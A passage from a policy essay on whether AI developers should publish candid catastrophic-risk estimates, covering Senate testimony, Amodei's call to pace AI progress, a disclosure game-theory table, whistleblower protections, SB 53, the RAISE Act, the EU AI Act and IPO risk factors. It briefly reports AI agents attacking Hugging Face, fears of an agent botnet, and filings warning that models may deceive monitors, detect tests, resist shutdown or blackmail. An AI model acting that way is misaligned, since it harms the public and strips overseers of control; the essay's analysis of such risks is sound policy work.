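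Altman did ask at the hearing for an agency to license the most powerful models. A witness with a few minutes to speak may also follow a senator's lead without meaning to hide anything. But Blumenthal had given him an easy opportunity to explain the 2015 warning, and he didn't take it. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that making developers get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

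Amodei's testimony to the same subcommittee in July 2023 was more alarming. He said that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks, but he did not give his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe until a podcast that October.

Leach studied all six of the subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. She found that industry witnesses focused on possible benefits and treated the technology as unstoppable, and that senators often repeated their claims without the caveats. For example, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet do so. At a later hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach is a critic of the industry and is more concerned with harms such as surveillance and energy use than with extinction. But if senators so easily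 treat a hoped-for benefit as real, they may also take a vague warning to be about something familiar, such as unemployment.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that the difference between public and private statements is deliberate. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but the public record shows that Altman used milder language in the Senate than in an interview four months earlier.

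### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei came closest to a candid assessment on 12 September 2026, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In January, he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a swarm of agents with the same motives but more ability could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged similar but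 less severe incidents at Anthropic, and did not treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone.

By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe, without halting progress. The AI safety writer Daniel Eth, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket to the car. Amodei proposed three steps:

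1. Developers let outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

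Amodei said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to show how a dangerous system would behave. Studying them, he said, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk.

In the essay, Amodei is candid about why he changed his mind and why Anthropic builds AI at all. He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He was specific about what the botnet could do and when, but he did not say how likely such an attack was, and a 1% chance would justify very different measures from a 50% chance.

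According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, but some readers thought Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's planned sale of shares, and others thought pacing was nowhere near enough. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. The planned sale gave Amodei a reason to attract attention and a reason not to frighten investors, so it doesn't show whether he was sincere.

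### The case for candour

The argument from consent is that developers are exposing people to a danger they never agreed to. A company testing a drug has to tell its volunteers about the known risks, and they can refuse to take part. If Hubinger is right, everyone alive has more than a 10% chance of being killed by AI within a decade, and nobody can refuse individually. Publishing a number would not amount to consent, but people need to know about the danger to refuse collectively, by voting for a government that restricts the technology. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how AI is used.

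Candour would also help legislators. They work slowly, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so they need warnings long before the danger arrives. The warnings also need to be specific, because it is hard to write a law from a general fear. Blumenthal had Altman's 2015 warning in front of him, and Congress did little. A legislator could do much more with a list of the findings that would make a developer stop, because the law could require the developer to stop when those findings appeared.

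If developers published their reasoning, outsiders could correct mistakes in it. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is an example. But outsiders usually lack the data to check a developer's estimate. Embedded evaluators would help. Amodei says they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

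Governments are not always well placed to check a developer's argument. CBS News reported that Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1 with security bodies outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Inside the United States, the Commerce Department has an independent centre for testing AI, but White House officials recently asked its staff to report informally to one of their offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the official tester may be under political pressure, universities and nonprofits have more need to read the developer's argument themselves.

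The last argument is that people are more likely to believe a company that admits things against its interest. This argument is weak for warnings about superhuman AI, which critics regard as advertising, but stronger for admissions that hurt a company's business or make it look bad. *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI put off its sale of shares until 2027, citing safety concerns. Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its safeguards is similar evidence, because no company would invent such a gap to attract customers.

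### The case against candour

A company's lawyers would probably be the first to object. If a developer writes that its work has a 10% chance of killing millions of people and one of its models later causes serious harm, the victims' lawyers will quote that sentence in court. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of technology advisers, wrote that developers face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. But silence offers limited protection, because a court can order a company to hand over emails in which its staff described the same risk. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that standard, a company that described a danger and took sensible precautions could be better off than one that ignored it.

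Candour could also help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the details of a biology test or the weak points of a monitoring system, but it does not apply to a probability estimate or to a company's reasons for building AI. It may apply to part of the plan for what to do if safeguards fail, since an attacker would like to know how long a company takes to shut down a stolen model. A developer could give such details to evaluators and publish the rest.

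Some people worry that the public will stop listening to warnings about AI. Altman gave his warning in 2015, hundreds of experts signed another in 2023, and most people carried on as before. In September 2026 Trump suggested that the people calling for guardrails on AI had also warned about climate change, which he considers a hoax, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Trippenbach and colleagues' research on campaign messages gives this worry some support. But a risk assessment does not have to be a campaign. It could be an estimate published in the same form every year, which most people would find dull but which would be useful to the regulators, insurers and researchers who need it.

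Another objection is that the numbers are falsely precise, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate the odds. Amodei also rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good objection to a single number, but a developer could give several, such as a 2–10% chance of catastrophe if all the leading developers slow down and 10–30% if none do. Ranges like these would reflect the uncertainty and show how much the developer thinks the choice matters. Words such as "low" are no more certain than numbers, and readers can interpret them in very different ways.

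Finally, candour might speed up a race. If a developer announces that whoever builds superintelligence first could control the world, governments may decide to build it first. Trump responded to the calls for pacing with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and China's Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. But governments could already see how powerful the technology was from the companies' products and promises. Leaving out the danger makes the race look more attractive, since it suggests the winner could control what it had built. The riskiest part to publish is probably the common justification that someone worse will build AI otherwise, because every competitor can make the same argument.

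The arguments for publishing are stronger than the arguments against, provided that developers hold back technical details that could help an attacker. A candid developer may still lose business to a silent one. This is a reason for a company not to publish first, but it doesn't make silence good for anyone else.

### When silence pays

In an example with invented numbers, two AI developers, A and B, have equally dangerous models. Each expects to make $10 billion next year, before allowing for accidents, and must decide whether to publish a candid risk assessment.

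If only A publishes, some of its customers get nervous and move to B, shifting $1 billion of profit from A to B. Investors charge A $0.5 billion more for funding, and answering regulators' questions about the dangers it described costs A another $0.5 billion. If both publish, customers and investors can't move to a rival that hasn't, so each firm pays only the $0.5 billion for answering regulators.

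Candour also makes accidents less likely, because outsiders notice mistakes. A serious accident at either firm would damage the whole industry and cost each firm $20 billion. The chance of such an accident next year is 10% if both firms are silent, 8% if one is candid and 5% if both are candid.

| $ billion | Both silent | Only A candid: A | Only A candid: B | Both candid, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
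| Starting profit | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Customers | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Investors | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulators | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Expected cost of accidents | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| **Expected profit** | **8.0** | **6.4** | **9.4** | **8.5** |

Each firm makes more by staying silent, whatever the other does. If B stays silent, A makes 8.0 by staying silent and 6.4 by publishing. If B publishes, A makes 9.4 by staying silent and 8.5 by publishing. Both firms therefore stay silent and make 8.0 each, although they would each make 8.5 if both published. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the decision whether to slow down in the same way.

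The public has much more to gain from candour than the firms do. If an accident would also cost everyone else $500 billion, reducing its probability from 10% to 5% is worth $25 billion a year to them, but it leaves each firm only $0.5 billion better off.

Some obvious remedies don't work. If the government promised that candour would never lead to extra regulatory costs, A would still make only 6.9 by publishing alone, because it would lose customers and investors. If regulators used A's report to question B as well, B's profit from staying silent would fall to 8.9, which is still more than the 8.5 it would make by publishing too.

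A rule requiring both firms to publish would work if the fine for silence were more than $1.6 billion, the most a firm could gain by staying silent (8.0 minus 6.4). Publishing would then be the better choice whatever the other firm did. A firm might also publish a reassuring report that left out the worst risks. If auditors caught only half of such reports, the fine would have to be more than $3.2 billion to deter them.

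Amodei argues for regulating every leading American developer because this "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. His November essay puts risk assessments first among five principles for a law. Mowshowitz supports the idea but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic already has one safety document for a California law and another that it uses "for real". The law would therefore depend at least as much on the quality of the auditors as on the size of the fine.

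Candour could also be profitable without a law. In the example, A would do better to publish alone if its honesty brought in more than $0.6 billion in profit from new customers instead of losing it $1 billion. Amodei describes something like this in hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. But he is describing his own company's success, and an engineer who likes careful testing may react differently to an official estimate of a 20% chance of disaster.

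### Proposals for more openness

In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who disagree about much of AI policy, argued in TIME for four kinds of transparency. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that year because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly. Ball was a sceptic of AI regulation who later worked in the Trump White House. They wanted developers to tell the public when their systems reached important new capabilities, even before release. Developers would also publish the goals and rules they train models to follow, along with their risk assessments and their arguments that the systems are safe. The fourth measure was protection for whistleblowers. Together, these measures would give outsiders much of the reasoning that belongs in a candid assessment, though not necessarily a probability.

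Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2023 post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* that the leading companies should state their reasons so that people could challenge those reasons. He noted that these companies said AI might cause extinction and admitted they didn't know how to control it, but were building it anyway. One possible justification is the belief that a competitor would be more careless. A company that relies on this justification ought to want an agreement that stops everyone.

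According to Mowshowitz, the blogger Scott Alexander has asked for a statement on whether an indefinite pause would be desirable or a mistake if every relevant country and company joined it. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer. So far Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which leaves it unclear whether he would want one if it were feasible.

### Employees who speak for themselves

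Employees can disclose the internal disagreements that their companies leave out, but for years some of them risked a lot of money by doing so. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements.

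The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to allow open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other methods had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

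*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, had many more signatories, all employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. By 28 July the letter had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). The total later passed 1,300. Axios reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

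More than three-quarters of these signatories gave their names, so many employees evidently felt able to speak openly. The letter can't show what share of all staff agreed with it, because people who disagreed didn't sign. A developer could find out in a week by surveying all its staff anonymously.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In his account, many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". He also told CNN that existing models could not cause extinction, which many reports of his warning left out.

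Several people confirmed part of what Coxon wrote. Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here", but thought that Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. Coxon and Hubinger therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether a responsible person should keep building the technology. A candid assessment should explain that disagreement, which the public learned of only because Coxon quit and Hubinger answered him.

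### The White House's response

Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel", and his posts ended with a warning to "Traitors, and Leakers", which an employee thinking of speaking out could reasonably have taken as a threat. The Indian Express reports that Trump has repeatedly called whistleblowers' warnings overblown.

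Some of Trump's senior staff were more worried. Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had been meeting other officials almost daily to discuss the risks and possible safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times article *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Bessent feared that AI cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. The gap Coxon describes between AI companies' public and private statements seems to exist in the government too, and it has the same effect on voters.

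Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One answer, as in the example of the two firms, is that a company may want a rule that costs it money if the rule also binds its rivals. Altman had written that weekend that pacing would be "well worth this cost".

Sacks made a better argument when he told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Slowing down alone could be futile if competitors carried on, but an honest risk estimate would be useful even if only one company published it. A developer does not need China's cooperation or an exemption from competition law to say how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

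## What the law requires developers to disclose

Safety laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to tell the public or a regulator how they test their models, and to report certain accidents. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose financial risks to investors. No American law requires a developer to publish its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

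### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. It also covers the company's safeguards, cybersecurity and internal oversight, and the company must review it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

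SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and safeguards, which gives them a reason to promise less. If one company promises to stop training any model that crosses a threshold and another promises to "consider appropriate measures", only the first promise is specific enough for a violation to be clear. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, although the law may have had nothing to do with that decision.

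An early accusation under SB 53 depended on this kind of wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only California's attorney general can sue over a violation of SB 53.

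Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. A large developer's report must include the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and explain the role of outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card with this information is enough. The law therefore requires little more of Anthropic, whose cards already run to hundreds of pages, but it sets a minimum for companies that would rather publish nothing. That minimum is low because a developer may summarise its results instead of reporting every test score.

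Developers can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. "Trade secrets" is a broad category that could cover much of what outsiders would need to check a developer's argument.

### Incidents and internal models

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which appear in a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025):

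- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

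The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

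The attack on Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI incidents made public in 2026, might not have qualified. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest, but it would apply only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The theft of a model's weights doesn't qualify until someone is hurt, and by then the thief may have made many copies. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

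Large developers must also assess the risks of the models they use internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months. According to a fuller copy of the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the final version keeps the summaries confidential. Anthropic therefore told the public more than SB 53 required when it discussed its unreleased Model 2 in its August Risk Report.

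### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban covers more than the documents the law requires, so a statement in a blog post or interview could violate it.

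The law makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and the model later does. If the developer ran good tests and believed the results, it has a defence. If it believed the claim but never tested it, the statement was probably not reasonable. If its staff had already found that the model could do this and had told the people who wrote the announcement, the statement was not made in good faith.

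Some reassuring statements that outsiders can't check would be worth investigating under this rule. One is OpenAI's claim in *Path to Astra* that its ordinary safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may well have had good evidence for this, and the attorney general could ask to see it.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to publish, only a fine above $1.6 billion would have made publishing the better choice. A company that considered only the fine would have little reason to obey, but real companies also care about their reputation and about losing government customers, so a small fine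 could still hurt.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe what they report. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* lists who an employee can tell, including the attorney general, a federal authority and a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

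This is part of what the 13 signatories of *A Right to Warn* asked for in 2024. But the law mainly protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem outside her own work may not be covered. The legislature also removed contractors from the protections. The law protects reports to the authorities and to colleagues, but the signatories also wanted to be able to warn the public if those reports failed.

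Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned from Anthropic shows what SB 53 leaves out, because he addressed it to the public and it concerned the direction of the whole industry. An employee who believes that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years describes an enormous danger, but a court might not consider it specific. An employee who knows that a monitoring system has been switched off has a much stronger case, even if the danger is smaller.

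### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference when both laws were still bills.

Two OpenAI incidents from 2026 show how the deadlines differ, assuming both laws had been in force and had covered them. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face and announced it the next day, well within both deadlines. It took at least 10 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, so it would have missed New York's deadline. It would have met California's only if it had learned of the breach in the last few days of August.

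Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028. This addresses a weakness in SB 53, which leaves the public to rely mostly on the developer's own account. An auditor with access to monitoring records could find that a safeguard had been off for months, whereas someone reading a system card would learn this only if the developer disclosed it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and to report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

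A developer that follows the Code sends the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each such model. The developer must estimate how likely and severe the main harms are and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is closer to a candid risk assessment than anything American law requires, although it covers one model and not the developer's whole project. The public isn't entitled to the full report, and the developer publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

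Officials who receive the full report can study details of a biology test that would be dangerous to publish. But if the AI Office accepts a weak argument in a report that outsiders can't read, the mistake may go unnoticed. METR could criticise Anthropic's February Risk Report only because it had access to the report.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
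| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |

The European fine is the only one in the table that rises with a company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the maximum fine of 3% would be $138 million. The company's 2026 revenue is several times higher, and the maximum will rise in proportion.

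### What companies must tell investors

American securities law requires companies to disclose facts that are "material". The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) added that courts should weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its size. A 1% chance of losing $50 billion can therefore matter more than a 50% chance of losing $10 million.

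A prospectus has to cover harm to investors, which can be very different from the harm to everyone else. In the example of the two developers, an accident cost each firm $20 billion and the rest of the world $500 billion. A prospectus has to cover the $20 billion, but it has to cover the other losses only if the company might have to pay for them. Extinction is an especially odd case. Mowshowitz jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if the company kills everyone.

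A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filing includes a prospectus with a "risk factors" section, which describes what makes the shares a risky investment. Listing a risk doesn't mean the company expects it to happen, as Satter, Wang and Dastin point out in a report on SpaceX's filing. The section also protects the company, because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to claim they weren't warned.

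The lists are so long because companies can be sued for leaving out a risk. Suppose that omitting one creates a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $1 billion. The expected cost is $10 million, whereas adding a paragraph costs almost nothing, particularly if the section already has 80 pages and few investors will read it all. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

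A long list of risk factors gives a company only limited protection from lawsuits. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook because its risk factors had described the misuse of users' data as something that could happen, when it already had. An AI developer could face the same problem if its models had broken into other organisations and it disclosed this only as a possibility.

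### The SpaceX prospectus

SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 20 May and listed its shares on 12 June, raising $75 billion. The filing was much more cautious about space-based AI than the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, who had called it "obviously the only way to scale" in February. According to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, SpaceX warned in the filing that its plans for computing in orbit relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability".

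The filing's risk factors also cover problems that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had caused or might cause. They mention allegations that people used the company's AI to make explicit images of others without consent. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the filing's description of Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as designed to produce less reserved answers. SpaceX also listed new laws as risks, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

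Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10–20%. But the business summary of SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, uses the word "existential" for the threat of extinction that comes from living on only one planet, and it presents that threat as a reason to invest in rockets. The summary describes AI mainly as an opportunity that needs more electricity than Earth can easily supply. SpaceX hopes to make AI "a force for human flourishing" and not a cause of "terrestrial resource depletion and instability".

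Four days after the listing, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that these included the departure of xAI's co-founders after SpaceX bought the company. The group argued that investors needed the information to judge the business, though a loss of senior staff could also affect safety.

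### The Anthropic prospectus

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026, and the public version came out on 26 October. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It attributed such concerns to people "within our organization" as well as to outside researchers, regulators and others, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Anthropic also warned that future models might resist being shut down or behave in a way resembling blackmail. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning that the whole insurance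 industry might not have enough money to cover an AI catastrophe.

In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges that its ability to assess its models is significantly limited because they may detect that they are being tested. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing describes decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release as judgement calls, and does not guarantee that the safeguards will be adequate. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. The company had partly answered that question elsewhere in September, when it said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week.

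On the largest dangers, Anthropic's leaders and staff have been more specific in public than the filing is.

| Subject | Anthropic's filing | What people at Anthropic have said |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" | Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, and Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% |
| Loss of control | AI systems could do harm "at scale without human intervention" | Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months |
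| AI that builds AI | Progress could outrun Anthropic's ability to evaluate new models | Amodei says that AI is already improving much faster because it helps to build its successors |
| Speed | Frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier" | Amodei says that developers must slow the pace |

The last row doesn't quite show a contradiction, since Amodei wants developers to slow down together. Mowshowitz reads the filing as confirming that Anthropic won't do most of this alone. He adds that Anthropic expects to fall behind its rivals unless its models can take over improving AI. So investors learn that the company's plan depends on models improving AI, a process that its chief executive considers too fast to be safe.

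Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the filing for mentioning existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and for playing the danger down. The wording about who has raised concerns supports him. It is accurate, but an investor can't tell from it whether the concern inside Anthropic comes from a few nervous employees or from the chief executive. A sentence giving Amodei's estimate would have been shorter and much more informative.

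Anthropic could answer that Amodei's estimate is already public. Courts judge whether a fact is material in light of everything investors can find out, so a company does not have to repeat every interview in its prospectus. The estimate is also a personal opinion with no date attached, and lawyers would be nervous about including it in a document that can lead to a lawsuit. These are good legal reasons for vagueness, but someone who relied on the prospectus would come away with a weaker impression of the danger than someone who had read Amodei's essays.

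OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI announced its draft filing on 8 June because it expected the news to leak. Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026. The company must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, so the risk factors in it may not appear until well into 2027.

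### AI washing

Companies can also mislead investors by exaggerating what their AI can do, which regulators call "AI washing". In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said it used its clients' data to make predictions, but it had not built the system it described.

In January 2025 the SEC took action against Presto Automation, a publicly traded company. Presto had claimed that its voice system removed the need for people to take orders at drive-through restaurants, although most orders still needed human help. Three months later, the SEC and the Department of Justice charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere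 made the purchases by hand, and that the rate of automation was effectively zero.

These cases are all about claims an investigator could check, for example by counting how many orders a person had to take. It would be much harder to bring a case against a developer that says it has reached AGI or is about to build superintelligence, because the developer could choose a definition its model meets or present the claim as an opinion. When Greg Brockman said in September that OpenAI had reached AGI, for example, he presented this as a personal belief.

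Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. Shareholders might have a case if a prospectus said the company believed it had built AGI, but the company's own tests had found that the model failed at most office jobs. Their case would be much stronger if the company had published a definition of AGI, which gives a company that wants to use the term freely a reason not to define it.

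### Candour or silence

Some people fear that punishing false statements about risk will make developers say less. This argument appears in the online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, where one contributor suggests that saying nothing in interviews and blog posts is probably safest. That is plausible because nobody can accuse a company of misleading the public about a danger it never mentioned, unless its silence makes something else it said misleading.

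Large developers have to publish frameworks and transparency reports, so they can't respond to the ban on misleading statements by staying silent. The ban probably makes these documents more accurate, since a company can't safely claim a safeguard it doesn't have. The argument that the ban encourages silence applies to what developers publish by choice, such as Risk Reports, essays and estimates of the chance of disaster. The good-faith exception should protect most of these, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against publishing them.

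Developers kept speaking publicly about risks in the first year of SB 53. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its Critical level, and Amodei published his bluntest essays. The law may have discouraged other statements we don't know about, and the 2026 incidents gave companies new reasons to speak. Still, if the law had strongly discouraged disclosure, it would probably have prevented at least some of these statements.

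There are signs that disclosure laws also lead companies to keep the required documents short and put the interesting material elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, has a separate safety document for California, and its prospectus is vaguer than its chief executive's essays. Readers who want to know what a developer really thinks may do better to start with what it published voluntarily.

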